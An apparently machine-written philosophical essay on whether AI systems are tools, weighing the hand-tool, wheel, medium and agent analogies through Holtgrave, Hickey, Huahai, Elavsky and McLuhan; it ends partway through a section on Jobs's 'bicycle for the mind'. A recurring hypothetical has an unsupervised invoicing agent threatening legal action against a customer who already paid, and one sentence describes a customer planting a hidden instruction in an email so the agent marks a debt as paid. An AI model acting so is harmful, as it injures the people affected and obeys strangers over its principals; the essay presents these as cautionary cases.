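# Are computers and AI systems tools? The hand tool, the wheel, the blank medium and the agent as analogies

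## What a tool is, and how an analogy supports a conclusion

A computer is a machine that follows a stored program, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that builds programs for work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a contract or planning a route. Most people explain both by comparing them with something older, such as a hammer, a bicycle, a blank sheet of paper or a servant. The comparison usually implies a further claim. A manager who calls an AI system "just a tool" is more or less saying that whoever uses it must answer for the damage, but would be making a different claim by calling the same software an assistant.

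The everyday idea of a tool is old and fairly stable. In an essay on the tool as a metaphor for AI, the think tank FreedomLab describes a tool as a passive thing that an active person makes and uses, and that stays where its owner leaves it. FreedomLab traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that a tree grows by a principle of its own, while a table gets its form and purpose from its maker. It concedes that today's AI systems have little in common with hammers, but still sees people treating AI as a tool whenever a company asks what it can do with generative AI.

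### What counts as a tool

Biologists need a stricter definition than the everyday one to decide whether a crow or a chimpanzee has used a tool. In 1970 Jane Goodall, writing as Jane van Lawick-Goodall, proposed that an animal uses a tool when it uses an outside object to extend its mouth, beak, hand or claw in reaching an immediate goal. Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition became the standard one. It requires the animal to use an unattached object to change the form, position or condition of something more efficiently, to hold or carry the object during use or just before, and to be responsible for orienting it properly.

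In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton (2007) questioned Beck's requirement that a tool be unattached. Beck excludes a rat that presses a lever in a cage, since the lever is fixed in place. But a bird that swung an anchored string so that a hook on its end caught the handle of a bucket would seem to be using a tool, even though the string is attached too. St. Amant and Horton concluded that "unattached" is a proxy for how much control the animal has over the object. They define tool use as exerting control over a freely manipulable external object, with the goal either of physically changing something through moving contact or of mediating a flow of information. They added the information clause for cases like the gorilla that tests the depth of water with a stick, but it also gives the definition some bearing on computers.

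In this account, whether an animal is using a tool depends partly on its goal. A wasp pounds the ground with a pebble, and a chimpanzee pounds the ground with a nut it wants to open. Both flatten the earth, but only the wasp has used a tool, because only the wasp was trying to flatten it. Control also matters, and it comes in degrees. A monkey that knocks branches loose as it flees is not using them as tools, even if they discourage its pursuers, but a chimpanzee whose hammer-stone slips from its grasp and cracks the nut anyway still counts as a tool user. The heron that scatters bits of biscuit to attract fish, probably the most interesting case for anyone thinking about machines, falls somewhere between. Beck counts this as tool use, but St. Amant and Horton doubt that it is, since the bird only gives the fish an incentive to come.

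St. Amant wrote on Oxford University Press's blog that a refined definition by Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck had superseded the one he and Horton proposed.

Philosophers start with how an object is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives their standard definition of an artifact as an object made intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Within that tradition, Randall Dipert distinguishes an instrument (a stone picked up and used for hammering), a tool (a stone shaped for hammering) and an artifact in his own narrower sense (a claw hammer, which its maker intends people to recognise as a hammer). Dipert would therefore call the unshaped stone in the chimpanzee's hand an instrument, although Beck counts it as a tool.

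An AI system and an automatic door both pass the philosophers' test, because people build them deliberately and for a purpose. The dispute over AI is about use, specifically whose goal the system serves and how far a person directs it while it works. The biologists' criteria therefore suit the dispute better, and they support a narrow definition, in which a tool is a thing a person uses for their own purpose and directs during the work. (Martin Heidegger's well-known discussion of the hammer is about how a tool appears to the person absorbed in using it, which is a separate question.) In ordinary speech, people use the word more loosely and call spreadsheets, search filters and voting systems tools.

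### A saw, a washing machine, a sheet of paper and an assistant

A saw is a tool in the narrow sense, but a washing machine is not, because its owner loads it, picks a program and leaves the room. It is an example of automation, which means that a machine or program carries out a task without a person directing each step. The border is gradual. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a range that begins with fixed automation, where engineers specify most of the steps in advance. The range continues through feedback control and adaptive robotics to goal-directed agency, where the objective stays the same but the system revises how it pursues it. A washing machine that weighs the load and adjusts the water is slightly past fixed automation.

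Paper, by contrast, is a medium, a material that people can make into many different works, such as a love letter, a map or a forged cheque. It does no work itself. Appleton, in *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, defines a medium as a means of expressing an idea and a tool as a means of working in a medium. A camera, for example, is a tool for working in photography. She also thinks the line between the two is fuzzy and doubts that sharpening it would help much.

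A human assistant is an agent, something that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. An assistant told to have the office moved by Friday works out that this means hiring a van, warning the landlord and labelling the boxes. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be an agent in any fuller sense, with intentions of its own. The same thing can also belong to more than one category. A laptop is a medium for the programmer who writes software on it, a tool for the illustrator who draws with that software, and automation when it backs up its files overnight.

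### How an analogy argues

An analogy, as the term is used here, is an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives its basic form: one thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The similarities usually support the conclusion, strongly or weakly, without making it certain. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that two cases are analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, even if their parts look nothing alike. An AI system therefore doesn't have to look like a hammer for the comparison to hold, but the person, the machine and the result must be related to each other as carpenter, hammer and nail are.

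In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, building on terms from John Maynard Keynes, set out a useful way to analyze such arguments. It can be applied to Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Hesse's method compares Earth with one of these planets, such as Mars, feature by feature. The features that the two planets share form the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the colder climate of Mars, form the negative analogy. Whatever is still unknown about Mars, including whether it has life, belongs to the neutral analogy. Reid was trying to move life from the neutral analogy to the positive one before there was evidence for it.

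Hesse, quoted in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, says the strength of such an inference depends on the extent of the likeness compared with the difference, and on the causal connection between the listed features and the new one. Freezing temperatures tend to prevent life, so the cold of Mars counts heavily against Reid's inference, while the number of moons hardly matters. Norton could find no formula in Hesse for weighing likeness against difference, and he argues that none exists, because each analogy depends on particular facts about its own subject. Counting likenesses is certainly not enough, since whales resemble fish in many ways but have no gills.

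A better approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Paul Bartha, is to ask first why the source has the feature in question and then look for that reason in the target. If the reason is missing, there is a disanalogy, a difference that blocks the conclusion however many other features the two share. British judges reasoned much like this in a series of negligence cases. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee the harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the product first. A court later extended the duty to an engineering firm whose careless repair brought down a lift. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, even though a crane resembles a lift far more than a bottle of ginger beer does, because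 he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

The same procedure works on the claim that AI is a tool. The argument is that people make, own, sell and replace AI systems as they do hammers, so a person who uses an AI system carelessly is responsible for what it breaks, just as a carpenter who swings a hammer carelessly is responsible for a broken window. These shared features are real, but the carpenter is to blame because a human arm guided the blow, not because the carpenter owned the hammer. The analogy therefore supports this conclusion only if the user guides the AI system in a similar way. If not, it could still support other conclusions, for instance that a firm may buy, sell or scrap its AI system as it would a hammer. Hesse asked for "no essential difference" between source and target, but the encyclopedia's objection seems right, because which differences are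 essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

### Three questions

People who compare machines with older things often draw conclusions about who is responsible for the result, how much the machine does on its own, and who controls it. All three already differ considerably among the four familiar objects.

| | Who is responsible | What it does on its own | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
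| Saw (tool) | The person sawing, or the maker if the blade was faulty | Nothing; it cuts only while someone pushes it | The user, stroke by stroke |
| Washing machine (automation) | The person who set it, or the maker if it malfunctions | The whole wash, in steps its engineers laid down | The user, through the choice of program and the stop button |
| Paper (medium) | Whoever wrote on it | Nothing | The writer |
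| Human assistant (agent) | The assistant and the employer, in shares that people argue about | Chooses the steps and judges when the job is done | The employer, through instructions that the assistant can misread or refuse |

How much a machine does alone, how much control people have over it, and how far they are to blame for what it does are separate questions. *Physical AI* points out that practical autonomous systems usually act within limits of authority and safety that people have set, and that a very sophisticated system may work under close supervision by design. An employer may also have to answer for an assistant's mistake despite having had no control over it at the time.

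### What "autonomous" means

The word that causes the most confusion is autonomy, because writers use it for at least three things.

The weakest sense of "autonomy" is running without step-by-step direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word this way, for the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A washing machine has this kind of autonomy, and a program that runs calculations unattended all day has a lot of it, even if it never makes an interesting choice.

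In a stronger sense of autonomy, a person supplies the goal and the system works out how to reach it. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this weak autonomy. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), engineers began with conveyor belts and assembly robots, whose goals and methods were both fixed, and used "autonomous" simply to mark a step towards flexibility about methods. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also distinguishes autonomy from other automation by active decision making.

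In the strongest sense, autonomy means choosing one's own ends. Kant meant something like this when he described a moral agent laying down its own principles. In discussions of AI, this sense covers a system that sets or revises its own goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) favours a three-level scale from 1990 partly because it allows for a machine that develops its own objectives. *AI Narrative Breakdown* denies that existing systems do this, because people outside the system still have to determine the goals and rules. Much of the alarm and much of the marketing around "autonomous AI" depends on switching from choosing means to choosing ends without saying so.

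*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives another definition, on which a system is autonomous if no one retains authority over how it pursues its goals, wherever those goals came from. A system is a delegate if its owner can still revoke or override its goals, but an autonomous agent if the owner wrote them at the start and kept no such power. This is a good distinction, but it is about control, and it is clearer to call it that.

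### The machines in question, and a letter about an invoice

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue text, and then train further to follow instructions. In a chat window it answers a question and stops. In late 2026 such models also run inside what the industry calls AI agents, where the model takes many steps by itself using software such as browsers, email and code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an agent as selecting intermediate steps, acting, examining the result and continuing without needing approval at every stage. This independence comes from how people have set up the system and doesn't imply consciousness. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues for grading such systems because a single standard would be too strict for some and too lax for others, and *Defining AI Agents*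 (2026) collects several scales for doing so. At the most autonomous end of one scale, the user only observes while the agent plans and makes every decision. This freedom doesn't show that the agent decides well, since a firm can give broad permissions to a system that handles long tasks badly.

Suppose a firm asks an AI system to collect its overdue invoices. An employee gives the system access to the accounts and an email address, types a short instruction and turns to other work. The system goes through the accounts, decides which customers owe money, and emails them. One of its emails threatens legal action against a customer who has already paid. Nobody at the firm asked for threats or read the email before it went out.

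The system ran without step-by-step direction and chose the means, including the threat, but the goal of getting paid was the firm's. The firm could have insisted on approving each letter, withheld the email account, or stopped the system at any moment, and it did none of these. The customer could plausibly blame the employee, the firm, the company that trained the model, or whoever built the invoicing product around it. It is hard to say whether the firm's unused power to stop the letter makes the letter the firm's own act, as a hammer blow is the carpenter's.

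## The hand tool: does a person wield an AI system?

A carpenter who drives a nail through a water pipe can't blame the hammer, and people who call AI a tool think the same holds for the firm and its letter. Their case is reasonable. An AI system does nothing until somebody starts it for a purpose of their own. Users get better with practice, as they do with a chisel, and a more skilled user could often have avoided a poor result. Some defenders also like the word "tool" because it keeps attention on people. Anoush Margaryan, who defends the tool view in a post for the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks that people have to reclaim "the centrality of the human" as well as regulate AI.

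If a person wields a language model, they do it with words rather than by hand, telling the system what to do and correcting it when it goes wrong. People disagree about whether this counts as guiding the work in the way an arm guides a hammer.

### The robot-painter and the toaster

The philosopher David Holtgrave gives probably the most careful defence of the comparison in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025). He begins with a fan who had ChatGPT write lyrics in the style of the musician Nick Cave. Cave objected that songs come out of suffering and that data doesn't suffer. Holtgrave notices that complaints like this treat the program as a writer and then fault it for lacking a writer's inner life. They make AI seem too much like an agent to be a tool, but still not enough of an agent to count as one.

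Holtgrave doesn't deny that one can define "agent" so that AI systems count, as computer scientists already do. He asks whether the label improves an explanation. Suppose a person and a machine both had a part in making something. Anyone who calls the machine an agent needs a coherent idea of machine agency, and must also show that including it improves the account of what happened. Holtgrave grants the coherent idea for the sake of argument. He then argues that if an account naming only the human explains the event at least as well, there is no reason to add a second agent.

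His simplest case is a painter who puts bread in a toaster. Saying that the painter made toast leaves nothing out, and it is simpler than saying that the painter and the toaster each did part of the job, in different senses of "did".

The painter then buys a robot that paints to order. It draws a single line well enough, but the more complicated the order, the further the picture strays from what the painter had in mind. So the painter learns to give finer, step-by-step commands and to predict the results, until the robot reliably produces what the painter wants. A bystander sees the robot doing most of the work and later tells a friend that a robot made the picture. The painter disagrees, because painters have always used something to make pictures, whether pencils, drawing tablets or robots. Holtgrave sides with the painter. He thinks that if the bystander and the friend had the same practical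 knowledge of the robot as the painter, they would have to agree, and would attribute any clumsy passage in the picture to the painter's mistake in using it.

Holtgrave takes this to show that, in general, people see agency in a thing when they lack the practical knowledge to use it. Someone who burns their hair by drying it with a toaster may feel that the toaster does whatever it likes, but this is a bad explanation of the burnt hair. He connects the habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. In Holtgrave's view, people typically fall back on this strategy when they face a black box, a device whose inner workings they can't follow.

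Dennett's example of the chess computer suggests that knowing a system better doesn't make talk of its agency go away. Even the programmers who wrote the chess program best predict its next move by asking which move would win. An experienced user of an AI system may be in a similar position. She might have learned that it will look for the quickest way to make an error message disappear, or that it keeps trying where a colleague would stop and ask. This knowledge is practical, but it is still about what the system will try to do.

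Holtgrave also expects the objection that nobody can know an AI system as the painter knows the robot, because the systems are black boxes even to experts. He points to research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and suggests that people may have mistaken a difficult explanation for an impossible one. He admits that this is speculative, but says the opposite view is too. His better answer is that a photographer needn't understand the physics inside a camera. By taking pictures, the photographer learns what the camera can and can't do, and how to fit intentions and handling to each other.

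Many people learn to use chatbots and image generators in this way. But companies retire their models, as the programming blog Brett Codes points out in *AI is not "just a tool"* (2026), and some of what users had learned then goes out of date. A camera bought today will behave much the same in ten years. Christine Haskell's *AI Is Not Just a Tool* lists several weaknesses of language models that cameras don't have. One is prompt injection, in which a stranger redirects the model by planting instructions in text it will read, which can't be done to a camera or a hammer. If a customer of the invoicing firm hides an instruction in an email to mark the debt as paid, the system may do so.

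Chance also separates an AI system from a camera, since the system often gives different answers to the same instruction. Holtgrave replies that chance is not a second agent. Dadaist artists used chance on purpose, and a person who throws dice intends a random result. He is right about that, but a person throwing a die knows its six faces, while the employee who left the invoicing system to run did not have in mind a range of possible letters that included a threat. The threat was also a means of getting the money, unlike a six on a die. A defender of the agent view would base the argument on this selection of means, and could accept everything Holtgrave says about dice.

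### Heidegger's hammer

Holtgrave also needs an account of what a tool is, and he takes it from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger distinguishes between two senses of "thing". A flower is "on hand" (*vorhanden*). It has a colour, a size and a location, and one can fairly reject the question of what it is for. A hammer is "at hand" (*zuhanden*). Someone who could list its weight and dimensions but didn't know that people hit nails with it would not understand what a hammer is.

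It is harder to explain what gives a hammer its purpose. Heidegger argued that a tool has its purpose only within a whole arrangement of equipment, which he called the *Zeugganzes*. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, boards are for making walls, and walls are for keeping out the weather. If builders printed their houses and no longer needed nails, the hammer would stop being a tool in that arrangement. Shape can't explain a hammer's purpose, because flowers have shapes but no purpose. Actual use can't explain it either, because a hammer is already a hammer before anyone uses it, and opening beer bottles with one doesn't make that its purpose.

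AI systems fit this account easily. A hospital uses one to make diagnoses, and doctors make diagnoses in order to choose a treatment. An artist uses one to combine styles, which may suggest a new style. Holtgrave thinks the account also explains why AI is hard to see as a tool. People look at the system by itself, at its fluent sentences and enormous network, but Heidegger held that a tool appears as a tool only in use. Someone might object that far more goes on inside an AI system than inside a hammer. Holtgrave answers that these inner processes are only further properties, like the colour of the flower, and that properties never determine whether a thing is a tool.

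Heidegger's test helps explain how a thing can be for something, but it is very easy to pass. The washing machine and a guard dog pass it, and a night porter arguably does too. The test also leaves out who guides the thing while it works, which matters to the narrow definition of a tool and is why the carpenter is to blame for the broken window. AI systems may well be tools in Heidegger's sense, but it doesn't follow that someone using one is in the same position as the carpenter.

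### The assistant whom a manager knows well

Knowing how to direct something and roughly what it will produce isn't enough to make it a mere tool. Suppose a manager has worked with the same assistant for fifteen years. She knows which jobs he does well, how to phrase a request so that he doesn't overdo it, and roughly what he will come back with. She knows him at least as well as the painter knows the robot, yet he is plainly not a mere tool.

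Engen (2026) uses a similar case in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), published in the Norwegian magazine Agenda Magasin. He accepts that people may get better at instructing AI systems with practice. People who buy services for a company also get better at writing specifications, he says, but that doesn't make the contractors tools. Someone else does the work, and the buyer has only limited control over it.

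Holtgrave sees the difficulty, and discusses a labourer on a building site who is both an agent and part of the site's equipment. He notes that Heidegger would not have described a human being in this way. He says that if the construction fails because of the labourer, it would be implausible to attribute the failure to the managers' lack of practical knowledge. He thinks this explanation is available when the agent is weaker and nonhuman.

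This reply isn't convincing. People do sometimes explain a worker's failure that way, for instance when a foreman gives an apprentice a job that needed a master mason. The explanation is implausible when the labourer understood the job and could have done it properly. That is a fact about the labourer, so the labourer's agency doesn't depend on what the managers fail to know. To treat the AI system differently, Holtgrave would have to show that it lacks whatever the labourer has. Perhaps he could, but he would then rely on the machine's inner properties, which he had told his critics to set aside.

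Nonhuman agents raise the same problem. A shepherd may know a dog far better than most people know their software, but the dog still judges for itself how to get round the flock. The heron in the biologists' debate can predict fairly well how fish will respond to a bit of biscuit, but St. Amant and Horton doubted that this gave it control.

Holtgrave credits the user's skill when the output matches the user's intention, and blames the user's lack of skill when it doesn't. It is hard to think of anything a machine could do that he would have to describe as the machine's own doing, and so hard to see what could count against his argument. He says in a note that much of the argument would apply even to artificial superintelligence, because it concerns when people should attribute agency and not what agency is. But an argument that gives the same answer for a toaster and a superintelligence can't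 depend much on what either of them does, though some readers will see that as a strength.

His demand for the better explanation is still a good one, and anyone can apply it case by case. If the painter decides every line and checks the result, an account that names only the painter is complete. But "The employee threatened a customer who had already paid" explains the letter poorly, because it omits that she never thought of a threat and that the system picked both the customer and the tactic. An account that includes these facts is better, whether or not they make the system an agent in any full sense.

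### Hickey, Huahai and the faulty drill

On 11 October 2026 Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, published "'AI' is Not a Tool". Another programmer, Huahai, replied the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill* (2026). According to Huahai, Hickey argues that language models are automation rather than tools because nobody can wield them, and that using one lacks intention, feedback, direction and expertise. Hickey also worries about what people lose when they hand over their work, such as the understanding they would have gained from reading a paper instead of a summary.

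The missing intention had bothered Hickey before. In *Thanks AI!*, posted around Christmas 2025, he mocked an email of thanks for Clojure sent under the name of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. He said it expressed an emotion that nobody had felt.

Huahai replies that unpredictability is a real limitation of language models, but that predictability, reliability and simplicity are standards for judging how good a tool is, not whether something is a tool. A blunt saw, for example, is still a saw. Brett Codes says that a power drill that sometimes turned in the wrong direction would be defective, and its owner would repair it or stop using it. Such a drill would still be a tool, though, and Brett Codes concedes in a footnote that something can behave probabilistically and be a tool. Engen is stricter and says a tool has to be predictable, as a calculator is, and that a good barista can make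 the espresso taste the same every time. This requirement would exclude too much, including a watercolour brush, which never leaves quite the same mark twice on wet paper.

Huahai is right about reliability, but control is different. A car with loose steering is a bad car that a person can still drive, but nobody can drive a car with no steering. St. Amant and Horton made control part of their definition of tool use for a similar reason. A language model can therefore still be called a tool when nobody is wielding it, just as a car with no steering is still called a car.

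Huahai also argues that a thing can be both a tool and automation. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run, does a great deal of work without supervision, and a spreadsheet recalculates by itself. People still direct both by specifying the inputs, examining the results and deciding what to do next. Huahai sees no reason to treat a program that generates text differently.

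One reason is that the programmer's code already settles what the program should do, so two correct compilers should produce programs that behave alike. A request to a language model for a program that reminds customers about unpaid bills leaves open what counts as overdue, how often to write and in what tone, and the model's output will settle these things. The more the user specifies, the more the model resembles a compiler, but by the time the resemblance is nearly complete, the user has more or less written the program.

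The better example is Huahai's programmer, who asks a model to explain some unfamiliar code, challenges the explanation, checks the source, tests a proposed change, rejects it and refines the request. The programmer has a purpose, directs the work throughout, and needs expertise to know what to ask and when the answer is wrong. If Hickey meant that no use of a language model involves direction, this case refutes him. It also counts against Engen's claim that you can't judge people's skill from the quality of the text they get an AI to generate. Engen compares generative AI to a radio, where the person who presses the button may get beautiful music but didn't make it. This seems true of someone who types one line and accepts whatever comes back. Holtgrave would partly agree, since he thinks a one-line prompt is to a finished song what a single brushstroke is to a painting.

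Huahai ends by saying that the useful distinction lies between wielding an instrument with skill and delegating work without adequate understanding or oversight. This is sensible, but it gives Hickey more than Huahai admits. If delegating is different from wielding, then a good deal of what people do with AI in 2026 is not tool use in the narrow sense, and the firm with the invoices was certainly delegating. Brett Codes notes that typing "try to hack into this server" into Vim, a program for editing text, commits no crime. The same words typed into an AI agent might lead to one. (The historian Yuval Noah Harari draws a similar contrast between AI and a knife.)

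Huahai criticizes Hickey most sharply for repeating the industry's talk of systems that "go rogue" or "conspire", which suggests human motives without establishing any. Huahai would call such events engineering problems. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it has no bearing on whether anyone was directing the software at the time.

Using an AI system skilfully also takes judgment, which using it may weaken. Engen cites a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI to look for early signs of bowel cancer then did worse at finding them without it. He thinks defenders of AI contradict themselves when they appeal to the user's critical eye. "Contradict" is too strong, because a skill can decline a long way before it disappears. But Huahai's programmer has to recognise a wrong answer, and a programmer who learned the trade by accepting the AI's answers may not be able to.

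### Errors that nobody sees

Haskell objects to the tool view on different grounds. Speakers on panels about AI, she says, like to call it "just a tool, like a camera". But when a photographer takes a blurred picture, everyone can see that it has failed, and the remedy is to take another. When a model flags a teacher as a cheater, a traveller as a risk or a family as ineligible for help, the output looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so the remedy is a hearing with evidence and an appeal. Haskell proposes using the remedy as a test. A thing may be a camera if the remedy for a wrong output is to take a better picture, but it is a system that makes decisions if the remedy is to file an appeal.

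As a test of what counts as a tool, this doesn't work. Plenty of ordinary instruments hide their errors. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy looks exactly like an accurate one, and a faulty breathalyser can cost a sober driver their licence. A speed camera is a camera, yet a driver who gets a ticket by mistake has to file an appeal. Haskell herself accepts that a photograph can mislead through its framing. Her test mostly picks out cases in which an institution acts on an output against somebody else, and institutions can do that with very simple devices. (Copyright law separates the camera from the model too, but on the ground of who counts as an author.)

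Errors that the user can't see are a much stronger objection to the argument from skill. Holtgrave's photographer learns by looking at the pictures, and Huahai's programmer learns by running the code. Both soon see their mistakes in a form they can recognise. An official who relies on a model to detect cheating sees only a list of names. If an innocent teacher is on it, the official won't find out unless the teacher objects and somebody investigates. After ten years of using the system, the official could be more confident but no better at telling true accusations from false ones.

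So even if practical knowledge did turn an AI system into a tool, some users could acquire it only if someone independently checked a sample of the accusations and told them how many were wrong. The employee with the invoices was in the same position. She would have learned about the mistaken threat when the customer complained, but if the customer had paid twice, she might never have found out.

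### Tools that are not neutral

People who call AI a tool often also accept the neutrality thesis, which holds that a tool favours no outcome, so any good or harm comes entirely from its users. For example, in June 2026 Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* asked whether people had forgotten that AI is just a tool, and added that with any technology, from rockets to medications, what matters is who uses it and how. But a person can accept that AI is a tool and reject the neutrality thesis, or the reverse.

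In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) agrees that AI is a tool and that it matters how people use it, then applies the slogan "just a tool" to cars. He argues that seatbelts save lives whether or not the driver is good, and that oil and gas damage the climate and cars have made American cities unwalkable, however carefully people drive. Even making a hammer requires wood and iron ore, and laws to protect the workers who cut the trees and mine the ore. A chair makes people sit still and face forward.

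These examples don't all prove the same thing. Someone could admit that making hammers uses up trees and still think that once a hammer exists, only its use matters. The seatbelt and chair examples are harder to answer because the design affects what happens to users even when they all use the object as intended. Like Holtgrave, Elavsky appeals to Heidegger, but to his later idea of *Gestell* ("enframing"), which Elavsky takes to mean that technologies shape who we are. The two draw quite different conclusions from Heidegger about how far the users of AI are in charge.

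Elavsky's remark that artifacts have politics goes back to Langdon Winner's much-cited essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which describes about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to discourage buses from using his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers were more likely to travel by bus, so the bridges kept them away from the beaches. In Winner's account, Moses had built his social prejudice into structures that would continue to exclude people after he died.

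The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual and traces it to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving, got out and measured one with his arm. He told Caro about it almost half a century after the event. Joerges also shows how the story changed as scholars repeated it. One retelling made Moses an architect and the parkways the only roads to the beach, neither of which Winner had claimed.

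Woolgar and Cooper's *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999) classed both Moses' bridges and Winner's bridges as "urban legends". Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that he had never set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses. Winner stood by the story in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, again relying on Koppelman's testimony in Caro.

Whether Moses meant to keep anyone out matters less to the neutrality thesis than one might expect. One version of Winner's argument, in which a designer builds a social aim into an object, does require intention. But a bus twelve feet high will not fit under a bridge nine feet high, whatever the designer wanted and however well the driver steers. Joerges recounts the sociologist Bruno Latour's similar example of an automatic door closer, which hinders small children, the very old and anyone carrying furniture,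 even if no one planned it. Latour adds that such effects depend on what else is around, and a low bridge would indeed exclude nobody in a city without buses. This is a reason to study a tool's surroundings, but it doesn't show that only the user's choices count.

In the 1970s, the social critic Ivan Illich asked how much control different tools leave to the people who use them. In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, Brake puts Illich's central question as whether users control a tool or are controlled by it and, through it, by its maker. Illich called a tool convivial if it gives each user the greatest opportunity to shape the world according to their own vision, and contrasted such tools with industrial ones, which leave much less room for this. On this view, a thing can be more or less convivial and still be a tool. It is also better to ask how convivial an AI system is than whether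 it is neutral. A language model that a person runs on their own computer and can alter would presumably be more convivial than one that a company can change or withdraw overnight, even if their output were identical.

Illich later came to think this work was inadequate, because the age of tools had given way to an age of systems. L. M. Sacasas builds on this in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026). He argues that a person can pick up a tool and put it down but can't stand outside a system, and that AI is a system in this sense, an environment that changes its users while they believe they are using it with care. He mentions a reader at a company of 600,000 people who reported that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. He also quotes the writer Charley Johnson, who thinks a person can turn down every suggestion and still end up somewhere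 they wouldn't have reached alone. If Sacasas and Johnson are right, Huahai's programmer has less control than she feels she has.

Sacasas has little evidence for this, as he more or less admits by calling the reader's report anecdotal. His remedy is also somewhat at odds with his diagnosis. He wants people to train their perception through a kind of asceticism, which can only help if a disciplined person can notice the environment's effects and resist some of them.

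He is more convincing when he warns that people can reject neutrality in words and keep it in substance. He quotes his friend Antón Barba-Kay on Pope Leo's encyclical about AI, in which Leo denies that technology is neutral, since it comes to resemble the people who invent it, pay for it, regulate it and use it. Barba-Kay objects that this is just what people mean when they call technology neutral, that it can serve good or ill and we have to choose well. This seems a little unfair to Leo. The usual claim of neutrality covers only users' choices, whereas Leo also includes the people who design and pay for the technology, whose choices shape the product before anyone uses it.

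Sacasas's own conclusion that AI is an environment and therefore not a tool doesn't follow either, because Elavsky's car is both. The driver clearly wields the car, steering it from one moment to the next. Cars have also shaped the city around the driver, where the shops are all too far away to reach on foot.

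## The wheel and the bicycle: machines as extensions of human ability

A driver steers a car and the engine powers it, but a cyclist does both. People who compare a computer with a wheel or a bicycle are usually thinking about the power rather than the steering, and mean that the machine adds to something a person can already do. But writers have also used wheels to make points that have little to do with each other.

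### The foot, the leg and the wheel

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan thought that every technology extends some part of a human being. He said that the wheel extends the foot, the book extends the eye, clothing extends the skin and electric circuitry extends the central nervous system (Kuhns, *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*).

McLuhan also had a theory of how machines come to extend the body. In 1964 he wrote that writing and money had sped up exchange, which put new burdens on people, and that the wheel relieved the pressure by moving a function of the foot outside the body. He therefore called it an "amputation" as well as an extension. The wheel, which he described as "the feet in rotation", does only one of the things that feet do, but does it much more intensely. Brey (2000) explains that McLuhan thought people mechanize tasks by splitting them into uniform parts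 that they can repeat and move around.

Each extension also brings what McLuhan, in *Understanding Media*, called a "never-explained numbness". His example was Narcissus, whose name he connected with "narcosis". In the book's chapter *The Gadget Lover*, Narcissus mistakes his reflection for another person and adapts to it so completely that the nymph Echo can't reach him, even with fragments of his own speech. People who confide in chatbots may seem similarly absorbed. Unlike a reflection, though, the invoicing system added something of its own, a threat that its user had never thought of.

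A part of the body doesn't always waste away when a machine takes over its work, though the word "amputation" suggests that it will. People who cycle to work use their legs every day, while people who drive there mostly don't. Both vehicles run on wheels, so whether the legs weaken depends on whether the traveller still has to power the vehicle, not on the wheel itself.

In the preface to his 1917 play *Les Mamelles de Tirésias*, the poet Guillaume Apollinaire wrote that when people wanted to imitate walking, they created the wheel, which doesn't look like a leg. He was defending art that doesn't copy appearances, but the remark also applies to machines. A machine can do a person's job without doing it the person's way, so a language model may be able to translate a contract even if it doesn't understand the contract as a lawyer would.

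Apollinaire's point also implies that a machine that reaches a human result by another route will probably fail in places where people don't. A wheel beats a leg on a good road but is useless on a staircase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, lists doctors' characteristic errors, such as clinging to a first impression, beside those of algorithms, such as relying on a misleading shortcut in the training data. A senior doctor who knows how junior colleagues go wrong may therefore be poorly prepared to catch the machine's mistakes.

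### Steve Jobs and the condor

Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, used the bicycle to explain what a personal computer was for. In a 1990 film about the Library of Congress, transcribed in The Marginalian's *Steve Jobs on Why Computers Are Like a Bicycle for the Mind* (2011), he recalled a study of how much energy different species need to travel a kilometre. The condor needed the least, he said, and humans came about a third of the way down the list. Someone at Scientific American then thought to test a human on a bicycle, and the cyclist "blew the condor away". Jobs called the computer "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds".

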